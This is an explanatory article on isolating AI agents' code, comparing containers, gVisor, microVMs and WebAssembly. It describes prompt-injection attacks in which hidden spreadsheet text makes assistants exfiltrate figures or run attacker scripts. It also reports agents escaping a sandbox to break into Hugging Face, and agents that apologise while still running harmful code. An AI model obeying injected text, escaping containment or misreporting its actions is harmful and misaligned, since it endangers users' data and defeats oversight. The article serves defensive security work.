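# When AI agents need a sandbox: untrusted code, public access, shared services and regulated data

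## What is a sandbox for an AI agent, and whom does it protect?

In computer security, a sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits which files, network addresses, processes and machine resources a program can reach. Security engineers have long run suspected malware in sandboxes, and web browsers routinely run each page's code in one. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, a research survey, defines the term more broadly, as any mechanism that encloses pieces of software and imposes a security policy on them. The security company Cato Networks explains in *What Is Sandboxing* that a test folder, a spare machine or a second developer account is not a sandbox, because nothing there stops a program from opening a file or connection it should not have access to.

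The word "sandbox" has two other common uses, and neither guarantees any such protection. Software companies often use it for a practice copy of a service, such as a payment system with pretend money, where mistakes have no real consequences. In AI testing this sense overlaps with the security one, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates agents in simulated environments and runs the riskiest tests inside virtual machines. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator lets firms try out a product under supervision, and a firm could take part in one while running its agent's code without any isolation. *A Global Survey of Sandbox Technology and Regulation* notes that the EU's AI Act requires such schemes.

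### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools in a loop. The programmer Simon Willison settled on nearly the same wording in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), after collecting 211 definitions on Twitter.

Suppose a software company runs an assistant that analyses spreadsheets and sells it to accounting firms. An accountant at one firm uploads a bakery's ledger and asks why the March expenses do not match the bank statement. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles a request, and the accounting assistant would work in much the same way. A program around the model, usually called the harness, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model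 replies with either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something, with arguments the model has written. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces an answer. A single question can lead to hundreds of calls.

For the bakery, the model might write a short Python script that compares the ledger with the bank statement. A code interpreter, a tool that runs programs the model has written, executes the script and returns a list of unmatched entries. The model reads the list, perhaps writes a second script to look for duplicates, and then replies to the accountant. The model never opens a file itself and acts only through tools, so limiting what the tools can reach limits the agent. The model also reads whatever the tools return, including any text that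 a stranger has put there.

The script can run in several places. With Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude writes Python and runs it on Anthropic's servers, in a container with no internet access. Codex's command-line version starts processes on the user's own computer. Other developers rent sandboxes from specialist companies such as E2B or Modal, and Python can also run inside the user's browser.

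The machine that runs the sandbox is called the host. The kernel is the core of the host's operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes. The Python script cannot read the ledger from the disk by itself, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the kernel fetches the data. Kernel code runs with full privileges over the machine, so a bug in any kernel code that a system call can reach may give the script control of the host and everything else on it.

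A tenant is one customer, or other separately owned body of data, among several on a shared service. Each accounting firm is a tenant here, but one could also treat each of the firm's clients as a tenant, since the bakery's books belong to the bakery. The choice will matter later. A session is one user's continuous piece of work with the agent, such as the accountant's afternoon with the bakery's ledger. Prompt injection is text, placed where the model will read it, that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a supplier's price list could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the ledger to some web address.

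### Boundary, policy and lifecycle

Luis Cardoso argues in *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (2026), published on his own website, that people blur three separate decisions when they talk about sandboxing: boundary, policy and lifecycle. He attributes many bad choices to this confusion.

The boundary is the barrier that the operator expects an attacker to be unable to cross, and operators can find it by asking what the code shares with the host. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, whereas gVisor, microVMs and WebAssembly each put something between the code and that kernel. Policy determines what the code may access within the boundary. For example, the script that reconciles the bakery's accounts needs one folder, a little memory and perhaps a minute of processor time, but no network access.

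Developers can easily get one of these right and the other wrong. A script that can access only one folder can still exploit a kernel bug if it runs on a shared kernel, and a script with its own kernel can send the ledger elsewhere if its internet connection is open. Cardoso thinks many agent sandbox failures are of the second kind, with no escape involved. He gives no count, so this is a practitioner's judgement, but it fits the attacks on spreadsheet assistants described below.

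A sandbox's lifecycle determines what survives between runs. The operator can discard everything after each run, keep a long-lived workspace, or save a snapshot and start each new session from a copy of it. Persistence avoids reinstalling the same packages for every question, but it can also leak data without an attack. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, documents a setting in which files, installed packages and copied code repositories persist across an assistant's conversations. If the software company chose that setting for its accounting assistant, a session about a builder's books could open in a workspace that still held the bakery's ledger.

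Closing a sandbox also doesn't necessarily delete what was in it. In the guide to its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, OpenAI distinguishes between the harness's record of the work, a saved session that a later run can reconnect to, and a snapshot of files that can be used to start a new sandbox. The toolkit also has an optional memory feature that summarises lessons from earlier runs in files the agent can read later. If an injected instruction got into those files, it could presumably influence sessions long after the spreadsheet that contained it was gone.

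The three decisions constrain each other to some extent. For example, an operator who wants snapshots needs a boundary that supports them, as microVMs and some language runtimes do. For a coding agent with many tenants, Cardoso suggests a microVM, access to the workspace and a short list of network destinations, and a fresh copy of a base snapshot for each session, destroyed when the session ends. A tool that only formats code could run in WebAssembly with one directory, no network and a clean start on every call.

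### Two directions of harm

Whom a sandbox protects depends on where the harm comes from. *SideKernel* (Dimitrios Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. It treats the agent itself as the adversary and assumes that the agent has full privileges inside the sandbox. The threat model is the same whether an attacker has injected instructions or the model has made a dangerous mistake on its own.

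Prasakis calls the boundary between the sandbox and its host the south boundary. It protects the host from malware and keeps files outside the sandbox from being deleted or altered. Harm can cross it in only one direction. The north boundary lies between the sandbox and every other machine, including those on the internet. It protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and protects outsiders from attacks the agent might launch. Harm can cross this boundary in both directions, because the channel that lets data out can also let hostile text in.

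In the accounting example, these are different parties. The software company owns the host, the bakery owns the ledger, and the outsiders don't know either business. If the software company spends its whole budget on the south boundary, it protects itself and its other customers on the same host, but the bakery's ledger may be no safer than before.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on spreadsheet assistants. In *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, by the security firm PromptArmor, a user opens a confidential financial model and imports a table of industry statistics from an outside source. The table contains instructions, hidden in white-on-white text, for the assistant to build an image formula whose web address includes the user's figures. The assistant inserts the formula without asking for approval, and when the spreadsheet tries to load the image, the figures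 are recorded in the attacker's server logs. Ramp told PromptArmor that it had fixed the flaw on March 16, 2026.

In a second demonstration, described in PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, one imported sheet led the assistant to run an attacker's script with the permissions the user had granted the extension. The script followed links in the stolen data to other workbooks, taking 12 workbooks in total. The attack worked even when the user had switched off automatic edits. OpenAI shipped a fix on May 31, 2026, according to *What the ChatGPT for Sheets data exfiltration bug teaches about AI security*.

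These were demonstrations, and PromptArmor reported no actual victims. Neither involved an attack on a kernel or a host. The data left through ordinary features of the product, so a stronger south boundary would not have stopped it.

Outsiders can be harmed too. Prasakis cites a case in which OpenAI's agents found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped their sandbox onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sandbox had controls on its north side, but the agents got past them.

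### What goes inside the boundary

Sandboxes differ in how much of the agent they enclose. The software company Red Hat looked at more than 20 sandboxing products and sorted them into three modes: sandbox the entire agent, keep the reasoning loop outside and run its tools inside, or sandbox only the code that the agent writes. The classification is useful, although Red Hat has a commercial interest here, as it plans to build one such product, NVIDIA's OpenShell, into its own AI platform.

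**The whole agent can run inside the sandbox**, with the harness, the tools and the generated code all within one boundary. Red Hat recommends this for developers' laptops and automated build systems, where the host holds real passwords and keys that the agent should never see. Anything that goes into the sandbox with the agent is still exposed. Harrison Chase (2026), in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, points out that the agent needs a key to call its model, so a hijacked agent can leak that key, along with its own code and prompts. Chase also quotes Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, who objects that no part of the agent can then have more privileges than the code it generates. If the accounting assistant needs to look up tax rates on the web, every script it writes gets web access as well.

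Anthropic first built its hosted agent service this way, with the harness, the session log and the sandbox in a single container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an injection then only had to get Claude to read its own environment, which held the access tokens. An attacker could use those tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Red Hat's version avoids this by having a proxy outside the sandbox add the credentials to each request, so the objection about keys applies to simple builds, not to every design that runs the harness inside the sandbox. Campos's objection is harder to get around, although OpenShell's network rules, which apply to individual programs inside the sandbox, are an attempt to do so.

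Anthropic now runs the agent's loop in a harness outside the sandbox and keeps the tools inside. The harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. If the sandbox crashes, the harness reports an error to the model and can start another. Sessions that need no sandbox no longer wait for one, and Anthropic found that the median delay before the first word of a response fell by roughly 60%. Red Hat recommends this placement for production systems and for platforms with many tenants. OpenAI gives similar advice and also recommends keeping billing, audit logs and human review outside the sandbox.

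The data inside the sandbox is still at risk if the network policy is loose. The loop is also at risk because it reads whatever the tools return. A line of white text in the bakery's ledger still reaches the model, and the model can still request any tool on its list. Keeping a key out of the sandbox prevents an attacker from stealing it, but the agent can still use the key on the attacker's behalf. In a Red Hat demonstration, Anthropic hosts the loop and the customer hosts the sandboxes, so the files stay on the customer's machines. However, the loop needs the output of every tool call, so any figures a script prints still go to Anthropic.

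**Only the generated code runs in the sandbox.** The agent runs on the operator's ordinary servers, with full access to credentials and internal systems, and sends the code it writes to an isolated environment. Red Hat considers this a reasonable starting point for a team with an existing agent, but warns that the agent process remains exposed and advises anyone with access to production systems to move to one of the other placements. Coverage can be narrow. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own tool for running commands. Tools from elsewhere that connect through the widely used Model Context Protocol have to enforce their own limits. An accounting assistant built this way might run its scripts without network access but still have an unsandboxed tool for sending email, and an attacker who injected instructions would target that tool.

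Red Hat separates the last two placements mainly by whether the platform or the developer manages the sandbox, while Chase treats them as a single pattern. Who manages the sandbox seems to matter less for security than what the process that runs the loop can do, and with whose authority, once someone else's text is in the prompt.

### Four cases

How much of this the accounting assistant needs depends on its circumstances, and four are common. Its scripts are untrusted code, meaning code whose behaviour the operator has not checked, whoever or whatever wrote it. The software company may open the assistant to anyone on the internet. It may serve hundreds of accounting firms from the same machines. And some of the ledgers may contain payroll records, card numbers or patients' bills, which carry legal and contractual duties.

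## How do containers, gVisor, microVMs and WebAssembly isolate code?

The accounting assistant's script first has to open the bakery's ledger, and most of the differences between isolation technologies show up in how each one handles that operation. On an ordinary Linux machine, Python turns the instruction into a system call. The processor switches to its privileged mode and runs kernel code, which finds the file from its path, checks whether the user who started the script may read it, and returns a file descriptor, a number the script uses to refer to the open file. When the script reads the file, the kernel copies the data from the page cache, the part of memory where it keeps recently used file data.

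Programs do almost everything that affects the rest of the machine through calls like this one. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026), an engineer's comparison of the main technologies, reports that Linux has roughly 340 of these calls, with tens of millions of lines of C behind them. Each technology is meant to reduce how much of that code an untrusted script can reach.

### Containers

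People use the word "container" both for a way of packaging software and for the usual way of isolating it. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Amazon engineers about their microVM software, points out this confusion. The distinction matters because an operator can package an assistant as a Docker container and still run it inside gVisor or a microVM. Here, "container" means the isolation method.

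A script in a container makes system calls to the same kernel as every other program on the host, but three kernel features change how the kernel handles those calls.

Namespaces give a group of processes its own version of some system resource. Linux has eight types, including ones for process numbers, network interfaces and user accounts. The mount namespace holds the container's own table of folders. When the script opens `/data/ledger.csv`, the kernel looks up the path in that table and finds the one folder that the operator attached there, which may have a different path on the host. The host's password file and the other clients' ledgers do not appear in the table, so the script has no path to them. A user namespace can add a further restriction, so that the kernel treats a process that is root (the all-powerful administrator account) inside the container as an ordinary user everywhere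 else.

Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use, and how many processes it can start. They stop a runaway script from exhausting the host's resources, but they don't restrict which files the script can open.

The third feature, seccomp, filters system calls before the kernel carries them out. The filter allows or refuses each call based on its number and simple arguments. It can block all calls that open files, but it can't block only those that open the ledger, because the file's name is in the script's memory, which the filter can't read. Docker's default filter blocks around 40 to 50 calls.

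Agache and colleagues regard seccomp as the most important security boundary of the three, but they explain that operators can't tighten it very far because blocking a system call may break programs that use it. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different calls, while Tsai and colleagues, whom they cite, found that a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needed 224. Programs can still reach the host's kernel through every call that the filter allows.

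Code in a container therefore shares the kernel with everything else on the host, including its page cache and other internal data. The code can escape if the kernel mishandles a system call that the filter allows, or if the software that sets up the container has a bug. The operator can also weaken the isolation. shayon.dev describes developers who turn on Docker's privileged mode to get one permission, which also disables the system-call filter and the limits on devices. A container can run almost anything built for the host's kernel. It cannot run software that needs a different kernel, such as a Windows program on a Linux host, and without extra privileges it cannot run software that installs its own kernel modules.

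Operating systems can also restrict a program without putting it in a container, and coding agents on developers' own computers often rely on this. Apple's Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux let a developer attach a list of permitted folders to a process. When the script tries to open the ledger, the kernel checks the file's path against the list, which seccomp cannot do. The programming tool Cursor uses both systems. Its agent can write to the open project and the temporary folder and can read most of the disk, but it needs the user's approval to write elsewhere or use the network. These policies work well when an agent mistakenly tries to overwrite the wrong folder. A hostile program that finds a kernel bug can probably get around them, because it still runs on the host's kernel, as it would in a container.

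### The record of container escapes

On November 5, 2025, Sarai announced three serious flaws in runc, the program that Docker, Podman and Kubernetes normally use to create containers (*runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, 2025). (Kubernetes runs containers across many machines.) All three flaws let an attacker get past runc's protection of `/proc`, a folder of special files through which the kernel exposes its settings. A container that can write to certain files there can take over the host.

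In these cases runc failed, while the kernel worked as designed. runc runs with high privileges while it assembles the container, and an attacker could trick it during that stage. The attacks therefore required control over how a container starts, in particular over which files and folders runc attaches to it. A malicious container image or Dockerfile, the recipe from which Docker builds an image, could provide that control. A coding agent that writes and builds its own Dockerfiles would have had an opportunity to attack, but the accounting assistant's script would not, because it runs inside a container that the software company has already built.

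The maintainers fixed the flaws with more than 20 patches, released in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Running the container's programs as an ordinary user, or using a user namespace that leaves out the host's root account, would have blocked the attacks that write to `/proc` from inside the container. AppArmor and SELinux, which add further access rules to Linux, gave weaker protection because one of the flaws let an attacker bypass their labels. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) adds that an attacker who escaped one container on a Kubernetes machine might gain control of all the others there, and possibly of the whole cluster.

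Ru (2026), in *Agents need their own computer. Here's how to give them one safely*, a guide for LangChain, argues against containers partly by citing a Linux kernel flaw that a 732-byte Python script could exploit on any major distribution. LangChain sells microVM sandboxes, so it has a commercial interest in this example. Ru doesn't name the flaw, but it appears to be CVE-2026-31431, or "Copy Fail", because the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* describes a script of the same size. Copy Fail came to light in the spring of 2026, and Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it using AI-assisted analysis.

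Copy Fail was a logic error in the kernel's cryptographic code. It let an ordinary user alter the page cache's copy of a file that the user had permission only to read. All the containers on a host share one page cache, so namespaces did not block the attack. Help Net Security's *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege escalation (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) traces the flaw to three changes, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each reasonable on its own. Reviewers can easily miss such a bug, and this one went unnoticed for about nine years.

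The kernel patch for Copy Fail was slow to reach users. According to the timeline in Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), the flaw was reported privately on March 23, and the kernel's developers committed the patch on April 1. Red Hat first rated the flaw as moderate and sped up its own releases only on April 29, when a working exploit became public. It released its first fixed product on May 4. In the five days between, its customers could block the affected function with a startup setting, and anyone running strangers' code in ordinary containers had good reason to do so. Meanwhile, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

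Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for its Kubernetes service include six, published between April 28 and May 14, 2026, about Linux kernel flaws that could give an attacker elevated privileges on the host. One covered Copy Fail, and two others covered the flaws that researchers nicknamed DirtyFrag and Fragnesia. In Autopilot mode, Google manages the machines and applies a default system-call filter. Autopilot clusters in their standard configuration were not vulnerable to the flaws in five of the six bulletins, in most cases because of the filter. The exception was Copy Fail, which uses system calls that the filter permits.

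A container limits what a program can reach. The kernel enforces those limits, and an attacker in a well-configured container has to exploit a real flaw to get out. Google treats each escape as a vulnerability that it has to patch, which would make little sense if nobody expected containers to isolate code. Google's advice in the Copy Fail and DirtyFrag bulletins, "We do not recommend relying on containers as a security boundary", therefore goes too far if read literally. Many writers on agent security repeat the claim in some form.

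The evidence supports the view that a container alone is too weak for code that may be hostile, because one bug in a very large shared kernel is enough to defeat it, and such bugs are common. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) makes this argument and recommends gVisor or small virtual machines for generated code, though without measurements. Sarai reports that the maintainers of LXC, an older container system, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure and don't count escapes from them as security bugs. Amazon acted on a similar judgement in the first version of Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. It used containers to separate one customer's programs from each other, but always put different customers in different virtual machines.

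### gVisor

gVisor's developers set out to protect the host against exactly this kind of kernel bug, as gVisor's *Security Model* explains. The script makes its usual system call to open the ledger, but gVisor intercepts the call and redirects it to the Sentry, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary process without the processor's privileged mode. The Sentry has its own code for files, memory, signals and processes. It looks up the path, and if the file exists only inside the sandbox, as many temporary files do, it can complete the operation itself.

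The ledger is on the host, and the Sentry cannot open host files directly. gVisor's architecture guide describes a separate process, the Gofer, that starts with each container and handles these requests. The Gofer has slightly more privilege than the Sentry and opens the ledger with a normal host system call. It may then pass the open file's descriptor to the Sentry, which can read the ledger without going through the Gofer each time.

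The host's kernel still does some of the work, but the script no longer controls the calls made to it. According to an estimate on shayon.dev, a script in an ordinary filtered container can make about 300 different calls to the host, with arguments that it chooses. The Sentry makes about 70, and its own code determines when and how. An attacker would normally need one bug to take over the Sentry and another to get from there to the host. The Sentry is written in Go, which rules out many common memory errors, but it has still had vulnerabilities.

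Google lists GKE Sandbox, its gVisor product, as unaffected in all six bulletins on the kernel flaws of spring 2026, including Copy Fail. Google is assessing its own product, but its assessment is consistent with gVisor's design, which keeps the script from calling the vulnerable kernel code.

gVisor protects only what happens after it starts. In June 2026 Google announced five flaws in containerd, the program that manages containers on each machine and prepares them to run. One could let a malicious image run a command on the host. Google listed every configuration of its Kubernetes service as affected, and Google Cloud noted that containerd processes an image's labels and device settings on the host before it invokes gVisor. The fix was a new version of containerd. Until it arrived, Google advised customers to let only trusted users create new workloads.

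gVisor also does not isolate two scripts in the same sandbox from each other, because they share one Sentry. An operator who runs several jobs in one sandbox needs additional namespaces and filters inside it, or a separate sandbox for each job. The Sentry implements around 200 of Linux's system calls, which is enough for most applications. Programs that depend on other calls will fail, as will programs that need to install a module in the host's kernel. Programs that read and write a lot also run more slowly.

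### MicroVMs

A microVM gives the script its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. When the script opens the ledger, the guest kernel looks up the path in its own file system, checks permissions and returns a descriptor. If the file's contents are already in the guest's page cache, the host is not involved.

If they aren't, the guest kernel has to fetch them from a virtual disk provided by a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor. The guest kernel queues a request that gives the monitor the block numbers but not the ledger's name. The processor then leaves the guest and returns control to KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that manages hardware virtualization. The monitor reads the blocks from a file on the host and copies them into the guest's memory.

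The processor keeps the guest out of the host's memory by translating every memory address the guest uses through tables that the host controls. These tables don't map to any memory that belongs to the host or to another guest. A script can exploit Copy Fail in an unpatched guest kernel and become root there, but it then controls only its own microVM. Agache and colleagues treat the guest kernel as untrusted for this reason.

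To get further, an attacker has to find a fault in the monitor, KVM or the processor, so the size of the monitor matters. When Amazon's engineers wrote their paper in 2020, QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and could emulate more than 40 devices. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines, written in the memory-safe language Rust, and emulated little beyond a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. Some monitors let guests open the host's files directly. The engineers chose not to allow this in Firecracker, because file systems are large and complicated, and a disk that handles only blocks of data exposes much less of the host's kernel. Firecracker still relies on KVM, which adds another 120,000 lines.

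Amazon also planned for a bug in Firecracker itself. A wrapper called the jailer runs each Firecracker process in its own namespaces, with a nearly empty folder and a filter that allows only 24 system calls and 30 device commands. A guest that took over its Firecracker process would still be inside a very restrictive container. The engineers consider these kernel features too weak to be the main boundary, but use them as a second one.

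Virtual machine monitors have had security bugs. The best known is VENOM, a bug in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller that could let a guest run code on the host. The security company CrowdStrike disclosed it in 2015, and QEMU's developers patched the controller, which hardly any guest still needed. Firecracker leaves out such devices, but it had a similar bug, a memory error in the newer device that carries messages between guest and host (CVE-2019-18960). Its maintainers fixed the error in 2019 with versions 0.18.1 and 0.19.1.

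The short list of devices also limits what a microVM can run. Firecracker cannot start Windows without major changes, and its original design does not support graphics processors, which rules out many machine-learning jobs. Cloud Hypervisor and a slimmed-down version of QEMU support graphics processors but have more code at the boundary. Ordinary Linux programs run unmodified, which is largely why Amazon chose virtualization, since its customers upload arbitrary Linux programs.

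### WebAssembly

WebAssembly programs cannot make system calls, because the format has no instruction for one. Engineers from the four major browser vendors designed it so that web pages could run untrusted code at high speed. *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the design. Each program comes as a module. Another program, called the runtime, checks the module, translates it into machine code and runs it.

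The accountant's Python script needs a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. When the script opens the ledger, the interpreter calls an imported function, which the module declares and the host supplies. WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a common set of such functions. The runtime's file-opening function checks that the path is inside a folder the operator has granted, opens the file with an ordinary system call and returns a descriptor. A runtime can't start a module until it has supplied every function the module imports, so the operator knows in advance every host function the module can call. If none of those functions opens files, the module can't open one.

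Two further mechanisms keep the module from bypassing its imports. The first is a bounds check on memory access. A module stores its data in linear memory, a single array of bytes addressed from zero. To read a value, the module supplies a 32-bit address, and the instruction may add a fixed 32-bit offset. The runtime computes the sum as a 33-bit number, so it cannot wrap around to a small address, and compares it with the size of the array. An access beyond the end stops execution. The module's machine code, its call stack and the runtime's own data lie outside the array, so the module cannot address them.

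The other mechanism restricts which instruction can run next. A branch can lead only to the start or end of a block of code that encloses it. To choose a function while running, a program gives the function's position in a table. The runtime checks that the position exists and that the function there takes and returns the expected types of value, and otherwise stops the program. Before running the program, the runtime validates the whole module in a single pass and rejects it if the types don't fit together.

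*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) concludes from this architecture that WebAssembly provides a "mathematically secure sandbox" in which hijacking a program's control flow is "mathematically impossible". The paper proposes a system for checking the actions of financial agents, and it bases its first claim on a post on the developer site dev.to.

Haas and colleagues defined exactly how every WebAssembly instruction behaves and proved that the type system is sound, so a module that passes validation cannot touch memory outside the locations it has declared. According to the *Soundness* section of the WebAssembly specification, this guarantee holds "with respect to the WebAssembly semantics", but a runtime is a large program that may fail to follow those rules.

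Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, failed to follow them in 2023. Its compiler combined addresses incorrectly on common Intel and AMD processors, so a module could read and write memory far beyond its own array. The flaw, CVE-2023-26489, was in the calculation that the 33-bit rule is supposed to make safe, and did not come from any known mistake in the proof. The maintainers corrected the compiler in versions 4.0.1, 5.0.1 and 6.0.1.

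Haas and colleagues also exclude the effects of imported functions from their semantics. A file-opening function that checks paths carelessly can expose the wrong tenant's ledger without contradicting any theorem about WebAssembly. The statement about control flow is too strong even inside the module. A buggy C program compiled to WebAssembly can still overwrite its own data, including the number that selects a function from the table. The runtime would then call the wrong function if its type matched the expected one. An attacker could redirect the program this way but would still be confined to the module and its imports, which is a valuable limit.

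WebAssembly code usually runs inside the runtime's own process, so it shares more with its host than code in a microVM does. An escape requires a bug in the runtime or in an imported function. Code that escapes gets whatever access the operator gave that process, which is a good reason to run the process in a container or a microVM as well.

WebAssembly's main practical limit is compatibility. It cannot run an ordinary Linux program until someone recompiles it, and programs that start other processes are hard to port. The shayon.dev post first described it as not yet viable for arbitrary code, then added a correction after Simon Willison pointed out how much Python support had improved. Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, includes the data libraries NumPy, pandas and SciPy. Pyodide would probably be enough for the bakery's reconciliation, but not for a coding agent that installs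 whatever packages a project requires.

### Processor side channels

Every boundary described so far controls which memory a program may address and which operations it may request. But programs on the same processor also share hardware they don't address directly, such as caches, which hold recently used data, and branch predictors, which predict the next instructions. Data loads faster from a cache than from main memory, so a program that carefully times its own memory accesses can sometimes infer what another program has just used. This kind of leak, called a side channel, can reveal a password or an encryption key over many observations.

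Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks published in 2018, made the problem much more serious. To save time, a processor runs ahead along a predicted path before checking whether the prediction was right or the memory access was allowed. If not, it discards the results, but traces of the data remain in the cache, where an attacker can detect them by timing memory accesses. A virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because guest and host take turns on the same processor core, and some processors can even run two guests on one core at once. The tables that keep the guest out of the host's memory don't stop the attack, because the guest infers the data from cache timing instead of reading it directly.

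Researchers are still finding such attacks. In September 2025, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, which let a guest on certain AMD processors extract memory from an unmodified QEMU monitor. Linux developers responded by clearing the branch predictor when control passes from a guest back to its monitor.

Agache and colleagues write that no single layer can stop all of these attacks on existing processors, so Amazon combines several measures. It turns off the feature that lets two programs run on one core at the same time, and enables the kernel's defences against the known attacks. It also stops Linux from merging identical memory pages from different guests, and avoids sharing files between guests, because shared memory makes timing attacks easier. Some of these steps reduce performance, and the engineers accept that operators in less demanding settings may skip them. Firecracker does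 not address leaks through power use or temperature.

Side channels are at least as much of a problem for the other technologies. gVisor's documentation warns that they remain possible when several sandboxes map the same host file into memory. Systems that run many customers' programs within one process, as some WebAssembly services do, are harder to protect because there is no process boundary between the programs where the processor or kernel can apply its defences. However, a side channel leaks data without giving the attacker control of the host, and the attacker's code generally has to run on the same physical machine as the victim's. A software company that gave each accounting firm its own physical machine would therefore remove most of the side-channel risk between firms.

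The table compares the boundaries as they apply to the script and its ledger. Side channels apply to every row.

| Technology | What handles the call to open the ledger | What the code shares with the host | What must fail for code to get out | What it cannot run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system policy (Seatbelt, Landlock) | The host's kernel, after checking the path against a list | The kernel and any files the policy allows | The kernel or the policy | Programs that need files or connections outside the policy |
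| Container | The host's kernel, using the container's own table of folders | The kernel and its page cache | The kernel, the container runtime or the configuration | Software for another kernel; kernel modules, without extra privileges |
| gVisor | The Sentry, with the Gofer for files on the host | The host's kernel, through a small set of calls | Usually the Sentry and then the host's kernel; or the software that prepares the container | Programs that need system calls the Sentry lacks; host kernel modules |
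| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The guest kernel, with the monitor supplying disk blocks | KVM and the host services that the monitor uses | The monitor and its jailer, KVM or the processor | Windows, and programs that need devices it does not imitate |
| WebAssembly | An imported function in the runtime | The runtime's process and whatever the imports expose | The runtime or an imported function | Programs that nobody has compiled to WebAssembly |

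## Why does running model-written code call for isolation?

When the accountant asks to have the bakery's accounts reconciled, the model writes a script to do it, and the software company's servers run it a moment later without anyone at the company reading it first. Nearly all such scripts will be harmless loops over rows of figures, but the company has to treat every one as untrusted code because it cannot tell beforehand which ones will be harmful.

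### From the upload to the answer

When the accountant uploads the ledger, the harness usually sends the model the question, the column names and a few sample rows, and the model replies with a Python program. Agent Sandbox's *Code Execution*, a guide to running agents' code on Kubernetes, describes the typical next steps. The tool creates a sandbox from a template, writes the program to a file inside it and runs the file. It collects the program's printed output, error messages and exit code, a number that indicates whether the program finished normally. Then it terminates the sandbox, and the output goes back to the model.

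The program that runs may not be the one the accountant needed, first because the model can make mistakes. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) tested 14 models on 2,000 tasks that involved analyzing electricity grids. First attempts often failed because the model invented functions that the simulation library does not have, misused parameters or mishandled tables of results. An invented function usually stops the program with an error, but other mistakes are harder to notice. With a simple repair procedure, a review confirmed that only 66% of the programs that produced the correct number had done the requested analysis. With the researchers' own procedure, the figure was 88%.

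A sandbox helps when a mistake in the code would destroy data, though it can't detect a program that runs properly and analyses the wrong thing. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (2025) lists overwritten files, exhausted memory and leaked private data among the accidents that generated code could cause. The accountant's script might, for example, overwrite the ledger with a tidied version, but the original would survive if the sandbox held only a copy.

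An instruction hidden in the ledger can take effect when the model reads the sample rows, or later, when it reads the output of its first program and writes a second. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a data-analysis agent whose code can run operating-system commands, so that whoever controls the data could steal files from the server. The review found only three papers on the security of agents that execute code, and calls this the most critical gap in the research. One document can also give an attacker continuing control. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes using one to take over a user's session with Microsoft Copilot, send it further prompts and read the replies.

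In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) measured how often such attacks work by testing six models in two open-source code interpreters on 25 kinds of harmful task, such as listing sensitive files. In one, OpenInterpreter, they planted instructions in the output of the agent's tools, and the attacks succeeded 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. In the other, they directly replaced the model's code with the attacker's, so the higher success rate there, about 77%, does not show how easily a spreadsheet could mislead a model. The newest model tested was GPT-5-mini, and current models may well do better.

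Ba and colleagues' scoring method will probably stay useful longer than their percentages. After each attempt, they inspected the files and running processes instead of relying on the agent's reply, because an agent can apologise that it cannot do something and still run the code. An operator who searches the logs for refusals therefore learns little about what ran.

The script may also import a package that the sandbox does not yet have. Python packages can run code when someone installs or imports them, so a malicious package can take control without changing the model's program. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites a flaw that the security company Tenable found in Google Cloud's Composer service. An attacker could have uploaded a package to Python's public index, and Composer would have installed it on every customer's instance. A model that invents function names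 can presumably invent package names too, and an attacker could register one of those names and wait for someone to install the package.

Attackers can also target the model itself. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) can lead a coding agent to execute malicious code. This could happen even when the ledger and the packages are all clean.

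### Inside the application's own process

The easiest way to run the script is without a sandbox. Python's `exec` function runs a piece of text as code inside the current program, so a developer can add a code interpreter to an application with one line.

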